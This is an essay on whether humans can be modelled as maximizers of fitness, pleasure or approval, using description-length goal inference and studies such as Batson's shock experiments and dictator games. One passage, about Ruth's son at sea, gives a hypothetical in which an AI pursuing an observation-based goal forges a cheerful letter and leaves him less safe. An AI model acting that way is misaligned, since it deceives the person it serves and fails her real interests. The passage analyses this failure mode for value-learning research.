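In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that people's brains represent fitness and aim at it. They argued that people execute adaptations, mechanisms that evolved because they solved particular problems for our ancestors, such as finding food, choosing mates and caring for infants. Each mechanism responds to cues that used to accompany reproductive success. For example, a taste for sugar led foragers to ripe fruit and now leads office workers to vending machines. The anthropologist Donald Symons made a related criticism of researchers who counted people's children to test whether a behaviour was an adaptation, because the number of children someone has today is weak evidence of what the mechanism behind the behaviour evolved to do.

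This account can explain low fertility without assuming that people are mistaken about how to spread their genes. According to the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, one of several compared in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, selection never shaped people to choose an optimal family size, because sex usually led to children until modern contraception separated the two. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has suggested that people evolved to pursue wealth and status, and to weigh family size against them, because these once predicted how many of their children would survive. Almost all children in rich countries now survive, but people still compete for status and have fewer descendants as a result.

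*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online post, restates the idea in terms of description length. It defines an agent's *telos* as the length of its behaviour, written as a program, minus the length of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. The second length includes the bits needed to pick out the agent's actual behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same function. The definition also allows for the extra length needed to turn a description of behaviour into a goal. A machine that does everything it can to make paperclips has enormous telos, since a short goal explains very complicated behaviour, while a pocket calculator has almost none. The author places humans in between and suspects that no utility function describes them much more simply than a list of their adaptations does.

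The author gives no measurements to support this placement. If it is correct, it weakens the case for treating either genetic fitness or reflective values as people's goal. A bundle of separate mechanisms may not serve any single goal especially well, including the one a person would endorse. The 2022 proposal allows for some incompetence, but the further people are from having a unified goal, the more the inferred goal depends on description length.

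Writers on AI alignment often compare evolution to AI training, and have used thought experiments to distinguish genetic fitness from what people value. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at leading you to safe places with plenty of food. They would also make you more attractive, in case enjoying art was helping you find a partner. A fitness maximizer would accept, but most people presumably would not. Most parents would presumably also keep loving a child whose mind moved from a body with DNA to a computer. In a harsher version of the offer, you die and a machine made from your atoms spreads your genes.

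Refusals like these can count as evidence even if nobody makes such an offer. A fitness maximizer could refuse by mistake, for example because she didn't believe the replacement would work. But a mistake is a less plausible explanation when someone understands the offer, believes it and still refuses because she likes scenery.

Defenders of the attribution reasonably point out that no small change to human psychology would have greatly increased our ancestors' fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. But this concerns how well human desires once promoted reproduction, and people can have such desires without aiming at reproduction. Some have also suggested that if humans settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes further than any other animal. However, people might settle the galaxy out of curiosity, for wealth or for safety, and their population would grow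 in each case.

### Why selection would not choose offspring alone

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, asked why evolution didn't give people the single goal of having offspring and leave them to work out that food and warmth would help. Their answer is that natural selection and individuals draw on different information. Over many generations, selection can produce a liking for fatty food even if nobody knows how fat affects survival. But selection can't supply the location of food this afternoon, which a hunter can find out by looking.

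Their model represents selection as a player called Nature that chooses an individual's utility function to maximize the individual's expected fitness. Fitness, y, depends on the individual's action, x, and on an unknown state of the world, σ. Nature has a signal, s, about that state, accumulated over evolutionary time, but cannot pass it directly to the individual. The individual has a local signal, t, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given t.

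If the individual also knew s, a utility function equal to offspring would work perfectly. Rayo and Robson prove that without that knowledge, such a function is generally not the best. Under certain assumptions, however, Nature can choose a function that adds to y a reward or penalty for particular actions, and the individual then does exactly what would maximize expected fitness for someone who knew both signals.

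In a simple example from the paper, fitness is highest when the action matches the state: y = −(x − σ)². Let λ be the relative precision of Nature's signal, a number between 0 and 1. The best action is then λs + (1 − λ)t, and one utility function that produces it is

U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)².

Suppose x is the amount of fat to eat, s = 10, t = 6 and λ = 3/4. The best amount is then 9. An individual who cared only about offspring and knew only t would choose 6. The additional term, −3(x − 10)², makes eating much less than 10 unpleasant, which raises the choice to 9.

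This pull grows stronger as Nature's signal becomes more precise relative to the individual's. Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers crossing Baffin Island in northern Canada, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. A strong inherited fear of large carnivores is useful because there are few good reasons to approach one, whereas the decision to cross a river depends much more on the circumstances.

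The example creates a problem for the inference rule. Suppose an observer evaluates the individual in ancestral worlds and, unlike the individual, knows s. The choice of 9 is then perfect for fitness but not for U, the utility function the individual actually has. With both signals known, the action that maximizes expected U is 9.75, because the observer's beliefs already take s into account and the additional term pulls the action towards s again. The observer would therefore find that the individual serves fitness better than she serves her own utility function, and fitness is probably also shorter to describe.

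The observer could correct the comparison by using the individual's own beliefs, but would then have to infer those beliefs too. The two goals are easier to distinguish once the world changes. If the best amount of fat is now 6 and the local signal correctly gives 6, the individual still chooses 9, which is too much for her fitness but is the best choice under U given her beliefs. Rayo and Robson mention contraception as one change that may have made the old arrangement less effective, and in a later version of the paper they apply the model to the fall in fertility that accompanied rising incomes.

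The model explains how selection could produce agents that value food for its own sake, but it doesn't establish which things people value in this way. Offspring still appear in U, but y depends on the action and the state, so one could write the same function without mentioning offspring.

### Evolution as the agent

Even if people don't pursue fitness, an agent detector might correctly find that some other system does. Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent, which he considers well grounded in many cases, from treating natural selection itself as one, which he thinks often leads to confusion. A search for agents might mistake natural selection for an agent, a concern raised in the 2022 proposal.

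One could score evolution by treating the environment as its observations and changes in gene frequencies as its actions. Suppose two variants of a gene exist at each of 1,000 sites in a genome, and the fitter one becomes common at 900 of them. A baseline that picks a variant at random for each site would do at least as well with probability about 2^−535, so evolution's performance score is about 535 bits. The goal of making the fitter variants common has a short description, so its combined score would be very high.

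As with Marta's brother and his tram, a baseline that favours simple policies would lower this score sharply, because "keep whichever variant leaves more copies" is a simple policy. Desmond and Huneman exclude some simple systems differently, by requiring that an agent itself help cause its goal to be reached. This rules out a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, though they acknowledge that where to draw the line is controversial.

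Genes complicate the search further, because their effects can conflict with the fitness of the organism that carries them. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from producing pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through the seed, so these genes can spread even though the plant can no longer father offspring. Okasha argues that this male sterility can't be the plant's goal, but that we can treat it as the genes' goal. A detector might therefore find several agents where an observer expected one.

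Kosoy's test for identifying the user would probably exclude evolution and genes, since neither reads a screen and types a reply. Evolution may continue to favour larger families regardless of what people want. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* argues that genes associated with having more children will spread. If so, average fertility could eventually rise, but this wouldn't be evidence that people today have been trying to maximize their genetic fitness.

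It is easy to treat fitness as a human goal without claiming that people want to maximize it. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online post, proposes using evolutionary theory to define human values for AI systems. It doesn't claim that people want to maximize fitness, and it argues that evolved moral intuitions only partly rank outcomes, so many utility functions are compatible with them. But the post also advises against giving moral weight to AI systems, partly on the grounds that this would be maladaptive. It compares giving them moral weight to eating too much sugar and dying of diabetes, though people have good reasons to avoid diabetes even if they never intend to have children.

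## Humans as maximizers of pleasure

A woman who chooses not to have children does little to spread her genes, but she may still enjoy her life. *Psychological hedonism* is the view that people ultimately want only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. On this view, people also want money, friends and their children's safety, but only as means to feeling better.

Hedonism can explain away many apparent counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought the rescue refuted him. Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them.

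### One desire instead of many

Much of hedonism's appeal is that it explains everything people do with a single kind of ultimate desire. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued that people sometimes want another person's welfare as an end in itself. They conceded that it is simpler to treat all motives as self-interested, as hedonism does, but thought that a theory's fit with the facts matters more.

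The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examined the argument from simplicity in their 1998 book *Unto Others* and doubted that hedonism is simpler. A father who wants his daughter to be safe for her own sake needs beliefs about how to keep her safe. A hedonistic father needs those beliefs and must also believe that her safety will make him feel better. Hedonism therefore needs fewer ultimate desires but more beliefs. Sober and Wilson also thought that simplicity should at most break ties between theories that are otherwise equally good.

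The combined score, g − K(U), counts one bit of added description length against one bit of improved fit. Suppose that adding concern for other people to a hedonistic goal makes its description 100 bits longer. The longer goal then scores higher only if a random policy is more than 2^100 times less likely to do as well as the person by that goal than by the hedonistic one. A 90-bit advantage in fit would be overwhelming evidence by ordinary standards, but the hedonistic goal would still score higher.

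The 2022 proposal subtracts only the length of the utility function, so the hedonist's additional beliefs don't affect the result. Kosoy's agency measure also counts the complexity of the agent's prior beliefs, so the additional beliefs could affect the result there. However, a father can learn from experience that he feels better when his daughter is safe, so this belief doesn't have to be part of his prior.

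Sober and Wilson argued that natural selection was unlikely to produce purely hedonistic parents, because a parent who helps a child only to relieve his own distress will stop helping if he ceases to believe that helping brings relief. Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, found none of their evolutionary arguments convincing. The belief might be innate and very hard to dislodge, in which case hedonistic parents could be as reliable as altruistic ones. This reply defends hedonism against the evolutionary argument, but under Kosoy's measure the innate belief adds bits, which offsets some of the bits that hedonism saved.

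Batson and Shaw point out that the pleasure people usually feel when they get what they want doesn't show that pleasure was their goal, though it can make hedonism seem obvious. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that such pleasure even depends on wanting something else first. A runner who finishes second is happy if she hoped to finish in the top three, but disappointed if she cared only about winning.

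Butler's objection to hedonism also explains why the inference rule might favour hedonism. If a person feels pleasure whenever she satisfies one of her many desires, a policy that serves those desires will also produce a lot of pleasure. Her g for pleasure could then be nearly as high as her g for the full list of what she wants. The goal "make this person feel pleased" doesn't have to include that long list, because her brain already contains it.

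### Felt pleasure, reward signals and innate rewards

A hedonistic goal could refer to felt pleasure, to the signal that the brain uses to reinforce behaviour, or to the innate function that computes this signal from the state of the body and its surroundings. These goals differ in description length and require different behaviour.

Felt pleasure and the reinforcement signal can both be goals defined by a signal and short to describe. For felt pleasure, this assumes that some identifiable brain activity corresponds to the feeling.

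Experiments on rats suggest that felt pleasure and motivation, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls "liking" and "wanting", depend on partly separate systems. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they licked their lips as much as healthy rats do when sugar water was put in their mouths, so they apparently still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

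Wanting can also come before liking. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a study of rats that normally dislike and avoid very salty food. When researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began to want it before they had tasted it in that state. They couldn't have been pursuing a remembered pleasure, since intense salt had always tasted bad to them. If human wanting also works partly like this, people will sometimes pursue things they don't enjoy, as in some addictions, which will lower their g for felt pleasure.

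Dopamine also makes the phrase "the brain's reward signal" ambiguous. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment when it was due. This pattern resembles the *reward prediction error* used in reinforcement learning:

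δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward just received, V is the reward expected from a situation onwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The error is positive when things go better than expected.

An agent that tried to maximize prediction errors would try to keep its expectations low or forget what it had learned. With a single reward and nothing afterwards, someone who expects 10 and gets 10 has an error of zero, while someone who expects 2 and gets 5 has an error of 3. The second person gets less reward but does better on this goal. Few people try to lower their expectations or forget what they know in this way, so g for this goal should be low even if prediction errors shape nearly everything people learn.

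A more plausible goal is to maximize r itself. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of where r comes from that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and learns its concepts during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that respond to things such as hunger, cold, injury and some social cues, and it sends rewards to the learning subsystem.

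In Byrnes's account, the genome can't specify "reward her when her friend is happy", because nothing in the genome determines which neurons will represent that friend. The innate circuits have to rely on many cruder cues, each with its own conditions. A program that wrote out the whole innate reward function would therefore probably be long, and it might be no shorter than some descriptions of what people value.

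The difference between the signal and the function matters when someone can tamper with the signal. Suppose a man could press a button that stimulates his reward circuit through an electrode. Pressing it would be the best way to maximize r, but it would not bring about the conditions that the innate function normally rewards, such as being warm, fed and uninjured. A program could refer to the function briefly by pointing to the man's circuits as they were before the electrode was implanted, but it would also have to work out how those circuits would respond to situations they never encountered.

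A person trained by a reward need not have that reward as a goal. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people formed from rewarding situations and then came to value for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* discusses a similar proposal by the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz. They count a desire for someone else's well-being as altruistic even if the person acquired it because having it was rewarding, though they consider this a less pure kind of altruism.

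### Choices that don't bring the most pleasure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *decision utility*, which is how strongly an option attracts someone when she chooses, from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad the result feels. In one of his experiments, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. They apparently remembered it as less unpleasant because it ended less painfully.

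Someone trying to minimize total pain would choose the shorter trial, so choosing the longer one is evidence against that goal. It fits the goal of having pleasant memories much better. Both goals can be described briefly and are hedonistic in spirit, so an observer who rejects one version of hedonism may infer another.

*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) starts from a different example. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but people who live there are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson ask why evolution would have produced this mismatch. They assume that the brain can only produce feelings within a limited range, and that people make mistakes when two options feel almost equally good.

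For example, suppose that a person's situation can be worth anything from 0 to 100 in fitness, that her feelings range from 0 to 1, and that she can't distinguish feelings less than 0.02 apart. If her feelings equal fitness divided by 100, she can't tell 70 from 71. Now suppose she moves somewhere that gives her between 60 and 80. If her feelings adjust so that 60 feels like 0 and 80 feels like 1, the difference between 70 and 71 becomes 0.05, which she can notice.

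The adjustment makes her better at choosing among the options she now has, but it also makes a fitness of 70 feel like 0.5. If she had stayed somewhere that gave her between 20 and 40, 30 would have felt the same. If she had foreseen this, she would have had no reason to move. She chooses the better place only because her decision utility doesn't take the adjustment into account.

If feelings adjusted this completely, every choice of where to live would lead to the same experienced utility. All baseline policies would score the same, so the move would add nothing to her g for felt pleasure, even though she planned it carefully and it greatly improved her life. Real adjustment is probably less complete, but to the extent that it occurs, some of people's biggest decisions provide little evidence about whether they maximize pleasure.

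### Taking electric shocks for a stranger

Batson and Shaw use a story about two colleagues to explain how to identify someone's ultimate goal. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who is rich enough to take her to a concert. Frank can't tell whether she wants him or the concert. Then she receives two tickets from her father, walks past Frank and invites John. Her attentiveness fits both goals, but inviting John once she has her own tickets fits only the goal of going to the concert.

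*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson et al., 1981) applied this method to helping. In the first of its two experiments, 44 female students each watched a recording of an actor, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she performed a task. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma made even mild shocks very unpleasant for her, and the experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

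Some participants could leave if they refused. Others would have to watch eight more trials. The researchers also gave each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly completed. Its answers were either very similar to the participant's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives the share of each group that volunteered:

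| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine different (low empathy) | 18% | 62% |

(If the groups were equal in size, the last figure should be 64%, or seven out of eleven.)

A person who only wants to stop feeling distressed should leave when she can, since leaving is less unpleasant than taking the shocks. Most low-empathy participants left, but most high-empathy participants stayed to help, which suggests that they wanted Elaine's suffering to end.

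Suppose a woman faces eleven situations like this and helps in ten of them, although she could always leave. The baseline policies choose between helping and leaving at random, with equal probability. Only 12 of the 2,048 possible policies help at least ten times, so her g for relieving other people's suffering is 7.4 bits. If leaving would always have relieved her own distress more easily, nearly every baseline policy does at least as well as she does at minimizing her distress, so her g for that goal is almost zero.

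Concern for others might add 100 bits to the description, far more than the 7.4-bit margin. At the same rate of helping and with the same coin-tossing baseline, she would need to face about 175 such situations before the evidence outweighed the extra length. She could plausibly face that many in a lifetime, and her policy also covers situations she never meets. But everyday situations rarely separate the two goals as cleanly as the experiment did.

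The calculation also assumes that leaving ends the distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that high-empathy participants may expect to keep thinking about Elaine after they leave, as most people would if they abandoned their own mother in distress. Helping would then be the best way to serve either goal. In the example, both goals would get 7.4 bits and the shorter one would win. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was associated with helping even when participants expected this to be easy.

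In another of Batson's experiments, the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". High-empathy participants behaved much like low-empathy ones and helped less when they could leave. Batson explains that they still wanted to help, but wanted more to avoid severe pain. If so, neither pleasure nor other people's welfare will fit their behaviour well on its own. A goal that combines the two would fit better, but it would need a longer description that also specified how much each counts.

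In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that participants helped because they felt a kind of oneness with the victim, which the researchers measured by asking people to choose between pairs of overlapping circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that helping would count as self-interest only if the helper believed she was the other person, and choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that she believes this. Batson's group also repeated the work with changes to the method and found an effect of empathy. In 2018, a preregistered study of 680 people confirmed that empathy is associated with helping. This is reassuring because the groups in 1981 were small, but the association alone doesn't show whether the motive is altruistic.

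According to Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, Sober and Wilson argued that experiments like these could not settle the matter because one can always invent another psychological benefit, such as avoiding guilt, to explain an apparently altruistic act. Batson objected in a commentary, also called *Unto Others* (2000), that experiments had already ruled out the explanations they offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Batson has excluded every alternative. Some participants may have feared punishment by God, who would know what they chose even when nobody else did. Others may have wanted to follow a moral principle or social norm, a motive that is neither selfish nor altruistic.

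An observer who applied the inference rule with full knowledge of a person's brain couldn't invent benefits for her. For each situation, the observer would have to work out from her brain whether she would feel guilty after leaving. The observer could also consider a world in which she can leave, forget Elaine and feel no guilt. If she would still take the shocks there, hedonism loses performance, and no hidden reward can make up for the loss. If she would leave, the evidence from the original experiment may have been misleading, at least about her.

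### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank. You would believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Lemos (2004) reports in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine* that Sober and Wilson thought none of the traditional philosophical arguments against hedonism worked. A hedonist could refuse to enter the experience machine because the thought of abandoning her family makes her miserable now, even though she would feel wonderful once inside. But then her goal is to feel good when she chooses, not to get the most pleasure over her life. Someone with that goal would also have trouble making herself visit a dentist.

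Refusing the machine greatly lowers g for lifetime pleasure, just as never jamming the meter lowered g for a high reading. Baseline policies that plug in can get more pleasure than a person who skilfully pursues it outside the machine all her life. But if worlds with such a machine have only 1% of the weight, the machine has to provide about a hundred times as much additional pleasure as her skill gains her in the other worlds for those policies to match her on average.

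Large majorities have refused versions of Nozick's offer in surveys. Felipe De Brigard suspected they might simply prefer the life they know. In 2010 he published a reversed version, in which students imagined learning they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. One group learned nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were rich artists living in Monaco.

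| Choice | More pleasure | Contact with reality | Familiar life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine | Enter | Refuse | Refuse | More than two thirds refused |
| Leave for an unknown life | Unclear | Leave | Stay | Slightly more than half left |
| Leave for prison | Stay | Leave | Stay | Almost nine in ten stayed |
| Leave for Monaco | Probably leave | Leave | Stay | About half left |

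In the Monaco case, about half of the students chose to stay in the machine, although pleasure and contact with reality both favoured leaving. Familiarity or attachment to people they knew in the machine probably influenced them. This weakens Nozick's argument, because familiarity could also explain why people refuse to enter. But it doesn't support hedonism, since a preference for a familiar life over a more pleasant one also lowers g for pleasure.

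Later studies tried to remove the influence of familiarity. Dan Weijers asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half of his life in a machine, and only slightly more than half of them chose reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about half of people would take a pill with similar effects, far more than would plug into a machine. People probably resisted the original machine partly because of the tank and the wires.

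These questions are imaginary, and people may not predict their own choices well. But if the answers are roughly right, they suggest that people differ. The machine would be strong evidence against hedonism for someone who would refuse it even with nothing familiar to lose, and no evidence against hedonism for someone who would accept the pill.

### Goals about things nobody observes

The experience machine is a problem for any theory that, like AIXI, defines goals in terms of what an agent observes. If a person's bodily feelings are among her observations, a program can read her pleasure directly from the history, but it must infer from letters and phone calls whether her son is safe.

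*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the obvious way to translate a goal about the world into a goal about observations. Let u be a utility function over states of the world and h a history of actions and observations. The translated goal is the expected value of u given h:

u′(h) = E[u | h].

If the observer averages performance over the same distribution used in this translation, every policy has the same average under u and u′, because averaging the expected values over all histories gives the overall expected value of u. Baseline policies therefore rank in the same order on both goals, and g is the same for each goal. No behaviour, including refusing to enter the experience machine, can distinguish the two goals.

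Translating concern for other people into a goal about observations also adds length, as it does for a goal about malaria cases, unless the observer supplies the environment distribution and its length isn't counted. The extra bits don't improve performance. Pleasure needs no translation, so a theory that allows only goals about observations is biased towards hedonism.

Although the person's own behaviour can't distinguish u from u′, an AI acting on her behalf could act very differently depending on which it maximizes. Suppose Ruth's son is at sea, and she wants him to be safe. She would think him 99% likely to be safe after a cheerful letter, and 40% after no letter. She doesn't consider that a letter might be forged. If an AI protects her son, there is a 90% chance that he is safe and writes home, and a 10% chance that no letter comes. The AI could instead forge a cheerful letter and leave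 him with a 50% chance of being safe.

| AI's action | Ruth's son is safe (u) | Translated goal (u′) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the son | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.931 |
| Forge a letter | 0.50 | 0.99 |

An AI that pursues u′ forges the letter. Kosoy notices this danger in one version of her protocol, where the AI acts alongside a person and maximizes a utility function defined on that person's actions and observations. She calls the result "an experience machine". In another version, the AI applies the person's utility function to its own observations. It might then seek the apparent experience of a person enjoying herself, without benefiting the actual person.

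The translation also makes it hard even to say whether two agents want the same thing, because different agents have different observations and no natural set of prior beliefs covers all of them. Ruth and her son both want him to be safe, but once translated, her goal would be about letters and his would be about waves.

Kosoy instead defines goals directly over *hidden* states of the world. An agent has an ontology, which is a set of possible states with partial rules for how they change and what the agent sees in each. A hidden reward function scores the states, whether or not the agent can observe them. For example, the function gives different scores to a state where Ruth's son is safe and one where he has drowned, even if the two look identical to her.

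Such goals are harder to learn to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that can always recover from its mistakes can try things and see which are rewarded, but an agent with hidden rewards may never find out whether an action helped. An ontology can also be wrong about the world, and Kosoy sees no reason why reality should match the concepts an agent cares about. She therefore looks for ontologies compatible with anything the agent might observe, and has since found ways to construct many of them.

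Her physicalist theory offers another answer. It defines values in terms of which computations the universe is running, which doesn't depend on any one agent's senses. Under either approach, an observer can consider the goal "Ruth's son is safe" without turning it into a goal about letters. Pleasure can still have a shorter description, since a program might locate it in Ruth's brain more easily than it could locate her son and determine what counts as safe. But an AI that attributed the right goal to Ruth would have a reason to protect her son.

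## Humans as maximizers of approval

A woman who wants other people to think well of her has a reason to refuse Nozick's experience machine, since nobody inside it would really admire her. Approval is therefore a different goal from pleasure, although other people's approval usually feels good. She might want the approval of real people or of an imagined observer, such as a dead parent. These two goals can lead to different behaviour when nobody is watching.

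Seeking approval explains a lot of public conduct because people praise what they value. If Nadia's colleagues admire generosity, she has a reason to give to their charity appeals whether she wants to help or to be admired. Even rebellion can be a way of seeking approval. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Social drives 2* that people who reject the prevailing norms almost always take their norms from someone else they admire. He adds that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. An observer free to choose the audience could explain almost anything as a bid for approval, but specifying the audience would add bits to the goal's description.

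Suppose Nadia's colleagues ask her for money ten times and she gives every time. If baseline policies decide by tossing a coin, one in 1,024 gives as often as she does. Her g is then 10 bits for both "help people in need" and "be thought well of by my colleagues". Ten more public gifts would raise both scores to 20 bits. As long as people are watching and praise what she values, only description length distinguishes the two goals.

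Approval is a goal defined by a signal, so the program that specifies it may well be shorter than the program for the alternative, particularly when the alternative is everything Nadia values and not just helping people. A program can refer to her colleagues' reactions without spelling out their standards of honesty, loyalty and fairness.

### Giving when nobody can know

In the *dictator game*, one participant splits a sum of money with a stranger, who has to accept the split. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which 70% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 24% of the money. The strangers didn't know who the dictators were, but the experimenters did.

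Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that this mattered. In each session they gave envelopes to 14 people. Twelve envelopes contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only slips. Each person opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, returned any ten of the bills and slips in it, and kept the rest. The returned envelopes all felt equally thick, and one returned without money might have started with none, so nobody could find out what a particular dictator had done.

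Two thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing. Four gave $3 or more, including two who gave half and one who gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they want others to think well of them, and predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare.

The average gift was about 9% of the money, so a comparison with the earlier 24% suggests that three fifths of the giving depended on an audience. But anonymity wasn't the only difference between the two experiments. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, changed only whether the experimenter could link people to their decisions. They found no significant effect in any of three games, so other features of the procedure may explain much of Hoffman's result.

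Giving also depends on whether people think they have earned the money. In another of Hoffman's treatments, participants won the role of dictator through a quiz, and the instructions presented the division as a sale. Only 4% gave $4 and nobody gave half, even though the experimenters knew how much each person gave. Someone who cares about fairness could behave this way as easily as someone who cares about her reputation.

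Even an anonymous dictator might not want the recipient to think that somebody had been mean. Koch and Normann tested this by posting the gifts to people chosen at random from British phone directories. Some recipients also got the instructions, so they could tell how generous the dictator had been, while the others got an envelope with no explanation. Fifteen of 36 dictators gave money when the recipient would know about the game, and 13 of 36 when the recipient would not. The average gifts were 10.3% and 9.4% of the money.

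With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, more than a third of the dictators gave money to a stranger who could not judge them, in a procedure that hid their choice from everyone else. Koch and Normann concluded that these dictators had internal reasons for giving, which could include concern for the recipient, the pleasure of giving, or a wish to think well of themselves or avoid guilt.

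The experiment may also encourage people to give, because dividing money is its only task. A later paper with the same title, *Giving in Dictator Games* (2012), tested this explanation and found evidence that dictators give to compensate recipients for their weak position.

### Paying to avoid an audience

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let students decide how to divide $10 with another person, then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave. If they accepted, the other person would get nothing and never hear about the game. A student who wanted money should have refused and kept all $10, and one who wanted to help should have refused, kept $9 and given away $1. Yet 11 of 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a second study.

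The second study included a private version of the game, in which recipients received any gift as an "additional payment" for an unrelated task. Only one of 24 dictators took the $9 and left. The recipient would not have known about the game anyway, so leaving had no advantage. Dana and colleagues compare the dictators who paid to leave the ordinary game to people who cross the street to avoid a beggar.

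To explain this behaviour, they adapt a formula from a model of tipping:

U = 10 − m − a|e − m|.

Here m is the gift, e is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much the dictator minds giving less than that. Suppose e is 5 and a is 0.5. Giving $5 is worth 5 to her, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. Leaving is worth 9, because the recipient doesn't know about the game and so doesn't expect a gift.

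Someone who maximizes approval would have given at least half and stayed in the game, because a recipient who has never heard of her can't admire her. The dictators who left apparently wanted to keep as much money as they could without disappointing anyone. Their choice is strong evidence that they had not planned to give out of concern for the recipient, but it also lowers their g for approval.

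People also avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber offered participants in a dictator game a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) reports that 74% chose the equal split. In another condition, there was an even chance that the $6 option was also better for the other person, and participants could find out by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When the $6 option was in fact worse for the other person, only 37% chose the equal split.

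Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with complete anonymity and made looking and not looking equally easy. The share who chose the equal split fell from 78% to 22%. But they had only 27 dictators, and the effect is probably smaller than either study suggests. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of people avoided the information and that the option of ignorance reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

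When choices in a dictator game are anonymous, the dictator may be trying to avoid thinking badly of herself. The economist Zachary Grossman tested this idea in two experiments. Many people looked at the consequences for others only after they had decided, and some paid to remain ignorant. If a person judges herself by her own actions, choosing in ignorance lets her act selfishly without learning that she is selfish.

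These results give widely varying estimates of how much generosity the desire for approval explains. In the two exit studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give abandoned their gifts, which suggests that about 40% of givers cared mainly about what the recipient would think. In the experiments on anonymity, the estimated effect ranges from almost nothing to three fifths of the money given. All of these studies involve small sums and mostly students, and they are weak evidence of how someone treats friends or chooses a career. But a goal that refers only to other people's opinions can't explain why a substantial minority give when nobody can know.

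### How approval could shape what people value

Byrnes thinks the brain has an innate *Approval Reward*. In his account, a person feels pleasure when her friends and people she admires seem to feel good about her or what she is doing, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad. The same reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, pursue status and follow norms.

Just imagining someone's reaction produces a weaker version of the reward. Byrnes suggests that people do this habitually, perhaps 10,000 times a day and often without noticing, and that the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when she puts on a pair, even if she is alone.

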